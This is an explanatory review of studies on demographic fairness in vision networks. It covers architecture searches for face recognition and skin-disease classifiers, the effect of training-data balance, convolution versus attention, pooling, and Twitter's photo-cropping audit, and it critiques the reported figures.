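| CelebA | SMAC_010 | 4.14% | 2.27 | 12.27% | 5.46 |
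| CelebA | SMAC_680 | 3.22% | 1.96 | 12.42% | 4.50 |
| CelebA | ArcFace | 11.30% | 4.60 | 13.56% | 2.70 |

According to the paper, SMAC_301 has both the lowest error and the lowest disparity on VGGFace2. In the table, though, the plain DPN has a slightly lower error and a slightly higher disparity, so neither model is better on both measures. An appendix table that covers four other fairness measures lists the DPN's error as 3.98 percent, which would make SMAC_301 better on both. The better evidence for the search is that none of the three remedies brought the disparity of DPN, ReXNet or Swin below SMAC_301's 0.23.

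After label flipping, SMAC_000 had a rank disparity of 0.03 on CelebA, which Dooley and colleagues describe as a 98.9 percent improvement over the best ordinary network, which had 2.63. Without flipping, SMAC_000 had a disparity of 2.18, a 17 percent improvement over that network. Flipping also raised SMAC_000's error from 3.25 to 5.20 percent. On the other two CelebA networks, it more than doubled the disparity and raised the error above 12 percent. Label flipping is not a reliable remedy, because its effects varied so much across three similar networks.

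The size of the accuracy gain is also unclear, because the paper's text and table disagree. On CelebA, the text gives an error of 4.35 percent for ArcFace and 3.10 percent for the best new network, while the table gives 11.30 and 3.22 percent. The new networks are better in both, but ArcFace's error is about 1.4 times the best network's in the text and 3.5 times in the table.

Rank disparity doesn't reveal how often the networks fail on women, but the other measures make it possible to work this out. SMAC_301 has an overall error of 3.66 percent and an accuracy gap of 3.0 points. If the test set has as many photographs of women as of men, the two error rates must be about 2.2 and 5.2 percent. The paper also reports an error ratio,

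| 1 − men's error ÷ women's error |

which is 0.58 for this network. That fits only if the 5.2 percent is the women's rate, since 1 − 2.2/5.2 = 0.58. The same calculation for the DPN, with its error at 3.98 percent, gives about 5.9 percent for women and 2.1 percent for men. Moving from the DPN to SMAC_301 would thus spare women about 0.7 errors per 100 searches and still leave them with 2.4 times as many as men. For ReXNet and Swin the factor is about 2.5.

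Which network looks fairest also depends on the measure. Dooley and colleagues tried two other search programs on VGGFace2, and one produced a network with 13.2 percent error and a rank disparity of 0.60, both the worst of the three. But it had the best error ratio, 0.49, because its errors had risen by a larger proportion for men than for women.

They also investigated why SMAC_301 had a smaller disparity by training a small classifier to predict a person's gender from the features in its last two layers. The classifier was right 68 to 70 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 95 percent using features from three versions of the DPN. SMAC_301 therefore recognises people about as accurately as the DPN, but gender is much harder to predict from its features. How well gender can be predicted is a separate measure from the accuracy gap, and one network is too few to establish that lowering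 it reduced the gap.

The new networks kept their advantage on photographs and groups that were not used in the search. On AgeDB, a collection of faces at different ages, SMAC_301 was 80.0 percent accurate, with a gap of 18.8 points between the best and worst age groups. The better of two DPNs was 71.9 percent accurate, with a gap of 22.5 points. The search had optimised for gender, not age, so the smaller age gap probably comes from better recognition overall.

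### Changing the share of women in the training data

In *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022) varied the data as well as the network. They trained three backbones, the small MobileFaceNet and two ResNets, with two margin losses each. Every training set had 70,000 CelebA photographs of 3,967 people, but the share of women ranged from 0% to 100%. The test set was always the same 14,000 photographs, split evenly between men and women. The table shows accuracy for two of the six networks.

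| Women among the people in the training set | MobileFaceNet with CosFace: men | women | ResNet-152 with ArcFace: men | women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.8% | 92.4% | 93.1% | 81.4% |
| 50% | 96.1% | 94.0% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 94.1% | 93.9% | 85.6% | 86.0% |

When the training data had equal numbers of men and women, every network was more accurate on men. The gap closed only when about 90 percent of the people in the training data were women, and it closed because accuracy on men fell. Accuracy on women was no higher at 90 percent than at 50 percent, so worst-group accuracy didn't improve. At this dataset size, a shortage of women does not limit accuracy on women once they make up half of the people.

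Reducing women's share of the training data from 50 to 10 percent widened the accuracy gap between women and men from 2.1 to 4.4 points in MobileFaceNet and from 5.0 to 11.7 points in ResNet-152. Choosing the right network therefore helps more when the data is skewed than when it is balanced. Accuracy on women fell most steeply as their share approached zero, dropping to 88.7 percent in MobileFaceNet when the training data included no women.

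The networks trained on equal numbers also help to separate the effects of design and data. Their accuracy gaps ranged from 2.1 to 5.2 points, so changing the backbone and loss could more than double the gap. But the women's error rate was always between 1.50 and 1.64 times the men's, which means that errors for both groups rose in roughly the same proportion in worse networks. We would expect this if photographs of women were harder for any network to match and the design mainly determined the overall error rate. The choice of network still matters, because a wider gap means more extra errors for women. However, the narrow range of ratios suggests that searching for lower error would have achieved much of what searching for fairness achieves.

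Cherepanova and colleagues then kept the number of men and women equal and varied how many photographs each person had. They found that a common training method can lower accuracy on the group with fewer photographs per person, because it shows the network every person equally often and so repeats those photographs many times. When women had only a fifth of the photographs, ResNet-152 with CosFace was right on 75.3 percent of women, compared with 88.6 percent when women were a fifth of the people but had as many photographs each as men. Without the repetition, most of the networks performed about equally well under both kinds of imbalance.

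### The gallery can hide a gap

The make-up of the gallery changes identification accuracy even when the network stays the same. Networks rarely confuse a man with a woman, so each woman added to the gallery is mainly a possible false match for other women. ResNet-152 with ArcFace correctly identified 92.0 percent of women when the gallery held 406 women and no men, and 95.0 percent when it held 41 women and 365 men. Adding more photographs of each person raises accuracy, because the network has more chances to find a correct match.

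This can mislead an auditor who splits a skewed collection at random into training and test photographs. Women will be rare in both parts, so the network will be worse at recognising them, but their rarity in the gallery will also make them easier to find. When 90 percent of the people in both parts were men, ResNet-152 with ArcFace had a gap of 3.0 points, compared with 11.7 points on the balanced gallery. The balanced gallery was also twice as large, but size explains little of the difference. The network trained on equal numbers of men and women had a gap of 4.6 points on a balanced gallery of the smaller size and 5.0 points on the larger one. An auditor who used random splits would therefore conclude that the network trained on 10 percent women was fairer than the one trained on 50 percent.

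### Networks that have learned nothing

Cherepanova and colleagues also tested two networks before any training, using ten random initializations. On a balanced gallery, both networks were better at matching men than women, though we might expect an untrained network to be equally bad at both.

Dooley and colleagues cite this experiment in their introduction as a sign that biases are "baked in to the architectures already". Cherepanova and colleagues, who include Dooley and one other author of the later paper, were more cautious. They wrote that there must be sources of bias they had not explored, which could confound studies like theirs, and called for more work.

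The photographs themselves could cause the gap. A network with random weights tends to give similar features to images with similar pixels. If men in CelebA keep the same hairstyle from one photograph to the next, while women change their hair and make-up more, then each man's photographs will look more alike and any network will match them more easily. The same would happen if more of the men's photographs came from a single event. Matching the photographs by their raw pixels, without a network, could test this. If men were still matched more accurately by the same margin, the architecture would explain little of the gap. If the margin varied a good deal between untrained architectures, the architecture would be part of the cause.

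*Initial Guessing Bias* (Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi, 2023) proves that a network's design can make it assign almost every image to one category before training begins. The effect depends on preprocessing, depth, max pooling and the activation function. A ReLU, for example, outputs only zero or positive values, which shifts the features of all images to one side of zero. The untrained network's decision boundary still passes close to zero, so most images fall on the same side of it.

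Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2025), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, extend the theory to normalisation. Placing it after the ReLU re-centres the features, so the untrained network's guesses are spread about evenly over the categories. Placing it before the ReLU, which is common practice, often leaves the guesses lopsided. This imbalance can carry over into training. In their experiments on balanced data, a network that started out lopsided was more accurate on the favoured category for some time.

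But the favoured category changes at random with the starting weights. Such an effect would help men in some runs and women in others, so it is a poor explanation for an advantage that men kept on average over ten starts. The theory also covers which category a classifier chooses, while the experiment on faces measured distances between features. The theory does not support the idea that architectures inherently favour men.

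### Later comparisons of faces

As of December 2026, no one seems to have repeated the full comparison of 29 architectures. The closest study in scale is about a simpler task, guessing gender from a face. In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with up to four loss functions and their combinations on seven sets of photographs, 266 combinations in all. They trained or fine-tuned all the models on the same collection, which had slightly more women than men.

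Four of the models were versions of one small convolutional network, so the effect of single changes is visible. Jaiswal and colleagues varied the network by adding two layers, residual connections (shortcuts that pass a layer's output directly to a later layer), or both. They then added other losses to the standard cross-entropy loss. The effect of a loss function depended on the layers it trained. In networks with residual connections, the added losses tended to raise accuracy on women and lower it on men. In networks without these connections, the effect was mostly the reverse.

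The test photographs mattered at least as much as the architecture. The small network was less accurate on men in a balanced set of Hollywood celebrities, and less accurate on women in a balanced set of cricketers, more than half of them from the Global South. Changing the layers or the loss never reversed either result. If the architecture itself were biased against women, it should not have been more accurate on them in the celebrity photographs.

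*Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues, 2026) compares two depths of the same backbone, both trained with the same loss and settings on 1.3 million photographs balanced across four ethnic groups. Whether the deeper network was fairer depended on the measure. With the deeper network, the standard deviation of accuracy between the groups fell from 0.93 to 0.67 points when each group had its own threshold for accepting a match. But with a single threshold for everybody, as at a passport gate, the inequality in false matches rose from 0.637 to 0.879, on a scale where 0 means equal rates and 1 means that one group has all the false matches.

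That rise, though large, probably comes from a few photographs. All the values that Linghu and colleagues report for this test set are very close to multiples of 1/33, which is what the formula gives if the four groups had only 11 false matches in total. A division of 7, 2, 2 and 0 gives 0.636, and a division of 9, 2, 0 and 0 gives 0.879, so moving two false matches from one group to another could account for the whole change. The deeper network also had the higher inequality on two other test sets, which makes pure chance less likely, but each depth seems to have had only one training run.

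The two backbones are also far more accurate than the networks from the search by Dooley and colleagues, reaching about 97 percent on AgeDB compared with 80 percent for SMAC_301. The training data differed, so the layers are not the only reason for the gap. Findings about how architectures rank at 80 percent accuracy may not hold at 97 percent.

### Architecture searches for skin disease

Searches for fairer networks in dermatology test data and architecture on the same task. In *The Larger The Fairer?*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained networks to tell five skin diseases apart, using images that mostly showed light skin. The accuracy gap between light and dark skin was 45 points for the very small MnasNet 0.5 and 19 points for ResNet-50. Larger networks usually had smaller gaps than others in the same family, whereas Dooley and colleagues found no link between size and fairness.

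The search produced a network with a gap of 17.6 points. ResNet-50, a network about four times as large, had a gap of 18.6 points. Every accuracy the paper lists for dark skin is a whole number of 81sts, which suggests that the test set had 81 images of dark skin. If so, the new network was right on 54 of them and ResNet-50 on 53, so the difference between their gaps amounts to one photograph. MnasNet 0.5 was right on 27, and that difference is far too large to be luck.

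Sheng and colleagues then retrained six of the smaller networks with five times as many images of dark skin. Every network's gap shrank, from a range of 20 to 45 points to a range of 14 to 19, and most of the difference between networks disappeared. They still argue that architecture can outweigh data, citing a gap of 22.8 points for MnasNet 0.5 with the extra images and 18.2 for ResNet-18 without them. But for the same comparison, their tables show a smaller gap for MnasNet 0.5 (18.2 points) than for ResNet-18 (21.6).

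*Data-Algorithm-Architecture Co-Optimization for Fair Neural Networks on Skin Lesion Dataset* (2024), by much of the same team, searched over data, training and layers together. The starting point was MobileNetV2, a common network for phones, which had a gap of 23.3 points. Searching over architectures alone reduced the gap to 17.6 points. Keeping the original architecture but adding data and using a loss that gave more weight to dark skin reduced it to 15.3 points. Combining all the changes reduced it to 15.1 points. Changing the architecture therefore narrowed the gap by 5.7 points on the skewed data but by only 0.2 points once the data and the loss had changed, although it still raised overall accuracy from 82.1 to 84.2 percent.

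Searching for fairness first produced a network with a gap of 7.8 points between accuracy on light and dark skin, compared with 15.2 points for the network that put accuracy first. Accuracy on dark skin rose from 69.2 to 71.8 percent, and accuracy on light skin fell from 84.4 to 79.6 percent. About two thirds of the reduction in the gap therefore came from lower accuracy on light skin.

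## Convolution or attention: do vision transformers treat groups more evenly?

The architecture searches on images of faces and skin disease mostly rearranged convolutions. A bigger change is to replace convolution with attention, as vision transformers do. Some researchers expect transformers to be fairer because they think convolutional networks depend heavily on surface texture, which cameras record less clearly on dark skin. The evidence from images of people is mixed. A study of fake faces held up to a camera reported that a transformer treated ethnic groups more evenly, while studies of facial expressions and occupations found more gender bias in transformers. In all three studies, the transformers and convolutional networks also differed in ways other than their layers.

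### The same face in two kinds of layer

In a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters, each output of the first layer depends on a 3-by-3 square of pixels. The square grows to 5 by 5 after two layers and 21 by 21 after ten. Pooling makes it grow faster, but the network still needs many layers to relate one eye to the other in a portrait of 224 by 224 pixels.

DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, cuts the same portrait into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers. From each list, an attention layer calculates three more lists, called the query, the key and the value. To update the patch that contains the left eye, the layer multiplies that patch's query by each patch's key, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each patch. A formula called softmax turns the 196 scores into shares that add up to 1. With only three patches and scores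 of 2, 1 and 0, the shares would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then multiplies each patch's value by its share and adds up the results. If the patch with the right eye has a high score, it contributes to the description of the left eye even in the first layer.

A transformer's attention weights depend on the picture, whereas a convolution uses the same weights for every picture. But a transformer lacks convolution's bias towards local patterns, so it has to learn from its training images which patches are relevant to each other. It tends to need more images as a result, and engineers usually pretrain it.

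### Texture or shape?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) made the link between convolutional neural networks (CNNs) and texture widely known. The study used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9 percent matched the shape for people, compared with 22.1 percent for ResNet-50 and 42.9 percent for AlexNet, an older CNN.

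Convolution makes it easy to classify by texture, because a network can look for small patterns all over the picture and add up the evidence. Geirhos and colleagues also tested a version of ResNet-50 that could use only 9-by-9-pixel squares, which are too small to show an outline. On ImageNet, the right category was among its five best guesses 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for the normal network. A network can therefore do fairly well on ImageNet without learning shape.

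The same layers can learn to rely on shape when the training images change. Geirhos and colleagues redrew ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the category. A ResNet-50 trained on those images classified by shape rather than texture 81 percent of the time.

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) partly shifted ResNet-50 from texture to shape using ordinary photographs. They augmented the training pictures with random colour distortion, blur and noise, cropped them less drastically and trained for longer. The share of shape choices rose from 19.5 to 62.2 percent, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 percent. Architecture had a smaller effect. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of every convolution chose the shape 20.2 percent of the time,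 compared with 23.2 percent for a convolutional version with the same training settings. However, each position could attend only to a seven-by-seven neighbourhood, so this experiment doesn't test the long-range comparisons of a vision transformer.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the texture bias itself in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the mixed pictures had texture all over, including the background, while the shape appeared only once. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80 percent of its accuracy when a filter smoothed the texture, but only 28 percent when they cut the picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. But by the study's own measures, the two treatments were not equally strong, since smoothing left about half of the texture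 and shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The effect of training is clearer, because a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 percent of its accuracy on the shuffled pictures.

None of these experiments compared groups of people. Geirhos and colleagues tested classifiers on images of animals and objects, such as bears and knives. It is a reasonable hypothesis that reliance on texture harms people with darker skin, since dark skin reflects less light and may show less detail in a photograph, but this needs to be tested separately.

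### Fake faces at the camera

A phone that unlocks by face has to reject a printed photograph, a replayed video or a mask. In *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) trained networks to tell such attacks from genuine faces. They used CeFA, which has 500 people from each of three groups (African, East Asian and Central Asian). They trained the networks only on the African and East Asian faces, and used the Central Asian faces to test performance on a group absent from training.

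The error in the table is the average of the share of attacks that the network accepted and the share of genuine faces that it rejected.

| Network | Pretrained on ImageNet | Error, African | Error, East Asian | Gap (points) | Genuine Central Asian faces rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 (convolution) | yes | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.10 | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S (attention) | yes | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.13 | 2.89% |
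| ViT-Tiny (attention) | no | 1.35% | 0.41% | 0.94 | 2.04% |

The 83 percent reduction that Ntung and colleagues report for DeiT-S has no clear meaning, because it compares gaps in two different measures. DeiT-S's gap of 0.13 points is in average error, the mean of the error rates on attacks and on genuine faces. The gap of 0.75 points is in accuracy, and comes from their earlier system, which used local binary patterns, a classical method that records whether the pixels around each point are brighter or darker than it. Suppose a test has nine genuine faces for every attack, and a system accepts 10 percent of the attacks and rejects no genuine faces. Its accuracy is 99 percent, so it is wrong on 1 percent of the images, but its average error is 5 percent.

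ResNet18 is a better comparison because Ntung and colleagues trained it on the same images and measured it the same way. Its gap was slightly smaller than DeiT-S's, and its error was lower for both groups. The two gaps differ by only 0.03 points, which is too little to rank the networks, especially because CeFA has about 56 images of each person and a network that fails on one image of someone will often fail on others. For groups that were in the training data, this study gives no reason to prefer attention.

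The case for attention depends on the Central Asian faces. ResNet18 rejected one in ten of the genuine ones, 3.6 times as many as DeiT-S. Part of that difference comes from the threshold. With each threshold set so that the network made both kinds of error equally often, the error rate on the test with unfamiliar faces would be about 1.9 percent for ResNet18 and 0.86 percent for DeiT-S, a factor of 2.2. But in practice nobody can adjust the threshold for a group missing from the data, so DeiT-S would still have an advantage.

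ViT-Tiny rejected even fewer genuine Central Asian faces, without any pretraining. This suggests that attention itself may help with unfamiliar groups, though the figure may not be reliable. Ntung and colleagues report that restarting ViT-Tiny's training could lower its overall accuracy from about 96 to 92 percent. Its 3.3-fold disparity between African and East Asian faces (1.35 against 0.41 percent) might also have been much smaller or larger with another seed.

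Separating the effects of attention and pretraining would take four networks, one for each combination of convolution or attention with or without pretraining. The study has only three. The pretrained DeiT-S had a much smaller gap than ViT-Tiny, but it was also a larger network. The missing network is a ResNet18 trained from scratch. If its gap were also close to 0.9 points, pretraining would explain most of the improvement for both convolution and attention. If its gap stayed near 0.1, that would suggest that transformers in particular need pretraining to treat groups evenly on a dataset of this size. Ntung and colleagues acknowledge that attention and pretraining probably both contributed and that the study did not separate their effects.

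The paper also appears inconsistent about preprocessing. The method section describes stronger contrast enhancement and brightening for African faces than for the others, applied to every network, but the discussion describes DeiT-S as fair without such treatment. If the method section is right, the results show how the networks perform when the software has each person's ethnicity, which would not be available on a phone.

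A similar problem affects *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026). The researchers edited X-rays to hide the patient's sex, using a network whose convolutional first half they had replaced with DeiT-S. The new version hid sex better, but the replacement also brought in ImageNet pretraining and removed the shortcuts that had carried fine detail straight from the original X-ray to the edited one. Removing those shortcuts could hide sex by itself.

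### Facial expressions

Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, reached the opposite conclusion about transformers. They trained seven networks to recognise seven expressions, such as happiness, fear and anger, on 404,755 pictures from four public collections. The data were unbalanced by gender and race. DeepFace, a program that estimates gender, race and age from a photograph, classified about 62 percent of the faces as male and 59 percent as white.

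They scored each network by taking the largest disparity for any expression on each of four fairness measures, then averaging the four results. The table gives this score for gender. It also gives a simpler figure from the same study, the difference in true positive rate between men and women, averaged over the seven expressions.

| Network | Layers | Accuracy | Gender score | Average gap in true positive rate (points) |
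|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | convolution | 54.7% | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| XceptionNet | convolution | 57.1% | 15.1 | 5.4 |
| MobileNet | convolution | 57.3% | 16.6 | 5.1 |
| CEPrompt | uses attention | 61.7% | 14.6 | 6.7 |
| POSTER | uses attention | 62.4% | 17.0 | 6.7 |
| CLIP | uses attention | 47.5% | 18.4 | 7.5 |
| ViT | uses attention | 59.2% | 19.0 | 7.3 |

ViT, a standard vision transformer, and CLIP, a model that learned from pictures with captions, had the highest gender scores. Much of the difference comes from one of the four measures, treatment equality, which compares the groups' ratios of missed cases to false alarms. Such a ratio can change a lot when either number is small. ViT scored 34.8 on this measure and ResNet scored 16.0. The average of the other three measures is 13.8 for ViT, 13.4 for MobileNet and 11.7 for ResNet, so MobileNet, a convolutional network, comes very close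 to the worst score.

The average gap in the true positive rate is better evidence against transformers. It was 6.7 to 7.5 points for the four networks that use attention and 4.3 to 5.4 points for the three that don't. But ViT was also 4.5 points more accurate than ResNet, so the gender that did worse on a given expression probably still did better with ViT than with ResNet.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained the networks differently. They trained the three convolutional networks and ViT for 30 passes through the data, but only fine-tuned the other three, for five passes. CLIP was the least accurate of the seven, and they suggest that training all of it might have improved its performance. ViT and POSTER had a learning rate one hundredth of the others'. Because there was only one network of each kind and the settings differed so much, the pattern is suggestive but can't be attributed to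 attention alone.

### Occupations

The networks in Mandal, Leavy and Little (2023), in *Biased Attention*, had more in common. All eight, four convolutional networks and four vision transformers, had learned from ImageNet. Mandal and colleagues trained each one further to tell chief executives, engineers, nurses and school teachers apart in pictures from a web search. One training set had equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. In the other, nine out of ten executives and engineers were men, and nine out of ten nurses and teachers were women. The test pictures were balanced. Their measure is

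accuracy difference = | accuracy after balanced training − accuracy after skewed training |

When their training data became skewed, the transformers lost an average of 17 percentage points of accuracy and the convolutional networks lost 11. The two families overlapped, since ResNet152 lost 18 points and the best transformer lost 13. This loss is a joint effect of data and design, and it does not measure the gap between men and women.

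Mandal and colleagues also report each loss as a percentage of the accuracy after balanced training, which lets readers calculate that accuracy. It is between 42 and 48 percent for the transformers and between 54 and 74 percent for the convolutional networks. After skewed training, the transformers must have classified only about 26 to 29 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing among four occupations.

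A transformer could have produced that result either by learning nothing useful from the skewed pictures or by learning only gender. In the second case, it would choose between executive and engineer for every man, and between nurse and teacher for every woman. On the balanced test, it would correctly classify half of the male executives and engineers, half of the female nurses and teachers, and no one else, which is again 25 percent overall. Only the second failure is gender bias. Separate accuracies for men and women in each occupation would distinguish the two, because a network that relied on gender would do much better on male engineers than on female ones.

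The further training also differed between the two families. Mandal and colleagues adjusted only the last two convolutional blocks and the new final layers in the convolutional networks, but eventually adjusted every layer in the transformers, at a very small learning rate. Training them this way on 3,600 pictures may explain part of the transformers' low accuracy.

### When group membership is a clue

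The three studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Ntung and colleagues compared error rates between ethnic groups, Hosseini and colleagues combined several kinds of disparity, and Mandal and colleagues measured sensitivity to skewed data. A network could do well on one measure and badly on another.

The tasks also differ in whether a person's group helps to predict the label. Everyone in the three ethnic groups of CeFA appears both as a genuine face and in attacks, so ethnicity does not help to predict the label. In the expression data, women made up about 38 percent of all faces, 48 percent of the happy ones and 17 percent of the angry ones. In the skewed occupation data, gender predicted the label even more strongly. Mandal and colleagues suggest that attention lets a transformer combine signs of gender from across the picture, including clothing as well as the face.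 If so, a transformer would rely on gender more than a convolutional network does when gender predicts the label, but ethnicity would not help it in the spoofing task.

Some of the results on expressions fit this explanation. For anger, the gap in the true positive rate between men and women was 11.0 to 15.4 points in the networks with attention and 4.6 to 9.0 points in the others. For happiness, where women were overrepresented, the results showed no such pattern. A direct test would be to train the same networks on expressions twice, once with the data as they are and once with the same share of each expression for men and women. If the explanation is right, the transformers' larger gap should disappear the second time.

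In face recognition, the Pareto-optimal models that Dooley and colleagues found were mostly convolutional but included a transformer, TNT.

### What the network learned before

*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that data matter more than architecture. This much larger comparison covers 131 CLIP-type models, with 55 architectures and 26 pretraining datasets. Each model has one network for images and one for text, and learns to give a picture and its caption similar features.

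Ghate and colleagues measured whether a model places one group closer to pleasant things than another. For each picture or phrase, they took its average similarity to 25 pleasant items, such as pictures of lakes and puppies, and subtracted its average similarity to 25 unpleasant ones. The strength of the association is

d = (average for group 1 − average for group 2) ÷ standard deviation over both groups

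If the average is 0.03 for young people and 0.01 for old people, and the standard deviation is 0.04, then d is (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.04, or 0.5. The researchers ran 26 such tests on each model, 3,406 in all. The tests covered race, gender and age, and also compared flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons.

They then used a regression to estimate how d depends on the pretraining dataset, the architecture, the number of weights and the number of training pairs, while allowing for differences between the tests. The reference dataset was CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a neutral marker. Eight other families of datasets raised d by 0.31 to 0.61 compared with CC12M. These increases were all statistically significant, and the largest came from data that a neural network had filtered to improve model performance. No architecture family had a significant effect,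 and neither did the number of weights or training pairs.

This finding concerns stereotyped association, not an accuracy gap. A model could associate pleasant words more closely with young faces than with old ones and still recognise expressions equally well in both, or it could lack that association and be much less accurate on old faces. The regression pools tests about people with tests about flowers and weapons, where a strong association mainly shows that the model has learned what most people think of wasps and guns. More accurate models had stronger associations on those tests, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82, so part of the increase from better datasets may be a sign of competence.

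The study provides weaker evidence about convolution versus attention than its size suggests. Only 17 of the 131 models had a convolutional image network, and all of them had a transformer for text. A non-significant result does not prove that there is no effect, especially with so few convolutional models. The study does show that pretraining data can make models differ a good deal, which makes CLIP's result on facial expressions hard to interpret. CLIP had learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so its gender gap could come from those pictures, its attention layers or its brief fine-tuning.

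OpenAI's original CLIP models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company trained versions with convolutional and with transformer image networks on the same captioned pictures. Mandal and colleagues used two models of each kind to assign occupations from a list of 100 to pictures of men and women. They measured the share of assignments that went to the three most common occupations, which were often stereotyped, such as housekeeper and beautician for women. For pictures of women, the top three made up 49 and 56 percent of assignments in the convolutional models, and 54 and 63 percent in the transformers. For pictures of men, they made up 46 and 47 percent in the convolutional models, and 45 and 50 percent in the transformers. The ranges for the two kinds overlapped for both genders, though two models of each kind are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

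## Pooling and picking the maximum: Twitter's photo cropping

Convolutional networks and vision transformers reduce hundreds of local measurements to one answer, partly by pooling them. The engineer chooses whether pooling keeps the strongest measurement or averages them all. In theory, this choice could favour groups whose photographs contain a few strong signals over groups whose photographs contain many faint ones, or the reverse. The best-known related case is Twitter's photo-cropping program, which cropped each photograph around its highest-scoring point and favoured women over men and white people over Black people. However, the program was not a classifier, and there are hardly any direct tests of pooling itself.

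### What each kind of pooling discards

Max pooling usually works on two-by-two squares of values, which halves the grid's height and width. If an edge in the image moves slightly but stays within its square, the output doesn't change, so the network tolerates small shifts. But later layers don't receive the edge's exact position, which can help to distinguish similar categories, according to *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026). Average pooling weights every value equally, which blurs small, distinctive features, according to *LIP* (2019).

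Many networks shrink the grid with strided convolution instead. The block of weights moves two positions at a time rather than one, so the layer skips the results in between. The output is the same as if the layer had calculated every result and then kept one from each two-by-two square, always from the same corner. *Detail-Preserving Pooling in Deep Networks* (2018) criticises this method because it ignores how strong the discarded results were.

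The table applies each method to two squares, one with a single strong value and one with four moderate values.

| Method | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Stride that keeps the first value | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Stride that keeps the second value | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first square scores higher under max pooling and the second under average pooling. With a stride, the order depends on where the strong value falls, so moving the camera slightly could reverse it.

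Suppose the values measure signs of a rash. The rash appears as a few distinct spots in group A and as a faint change over a wide area in group B. A classifier that reports a rash when the maximum exceeds 0.6 finds it in A and misses it in B. One that reports a rash when the average exceeds 0.4 does the opposite. Training on equal numbers of images from each group would not remove the difference between these two rules.

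Pathology software often splits a slide into many small regions and pools their scores. *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that averaging can hide a few diseased regions among many healthy ones, while taking the maximum can raise a false alarm if one healthy region scores high. Max pooling could therefore produce more false positives in a group whose images contain more dust, glare or clutter.

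Training may prevent much of this, because the layers before pooling adapt to it. A convolution that adds up the four values before max pooling would give 1.2 for the first square and 2.0 for the second, so faint, widespread evidence can still produce the larger value. Only experiments can show whether a trained network learns to do this for every group.

### How Twitter cropped photographs

Twitter cropped the photographs in its feed to give their previews a consistent size. Its early software centred the preview on the most prominent face, but it often missed faces and could not handle pictures without any. Twitter's *Smart Auto Cropping of Images* describes the replacement introduced in 2018. A network learned from eye-tracking records to predict how strongly each part of a picture attracts people's gaze, a property called saliency. It scored a grid of points, and the program cropped the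 picture around the highest-scoring one. If the left and right halves had nearly the same scores, the program cropped around the centre.

In September 2020, users complained that the previews favoured white faces. The programmer Tony Arcieri uploaded tall images containing both Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell, and the previews showed McConnell. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reports that replacing a red tie with a blue one did not change the result, but inverting the image's colours did.

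Twitter had tested the program before its release and found no racial or gender bias. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), that test used 200 combined pictures for each pair of groups. At that size, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way. If the program chose one group 54 percent of the time, the test would detect the preference only about one time in five.

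### The larger audit

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, three researchers at Twitter, repeated the test on a larger scale in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected photographs of celebrities: 621 of Black women, 1,348 of Black men, 213 of white women and 606 of white men. For each pair of groups, they drew one photograph at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which photograph contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pair. If the cropping model favored neither group, each group's photograph would contain that point half of the time.

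Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports the first four results in the table as differences from 50 percent, which are converted here. The last result comes from the audit paper.

| Comparison | First group chosen |
|---|---|
| Women against men | 58% |
| White people against Black people | 54% |
| White women against Black women | 57% |
| White men against Black men | 52% |
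| White women against Black men | 63.5% |

Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of 1 point, which accounts only for the random pairing of these photographs. Each photograph of a white woman appeared about 47 times per comparison, so a few unusual ones could influence the result. The margin for white women in general must be wider, and the 2-point difference between white and Black men might not hold for another set of celebrities.

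The preference by race also depended on the surroundings. When the researchers scored each photograph separately and then compared the highest scores, women still ranked above men. But among men the preference switched from white faces to Black faces, and among women the preference for white faces weakened. The researchers suggest, but did not establish, that lighter skin stood out more in the joined pictures because most of the photographs had dark backgrounds.

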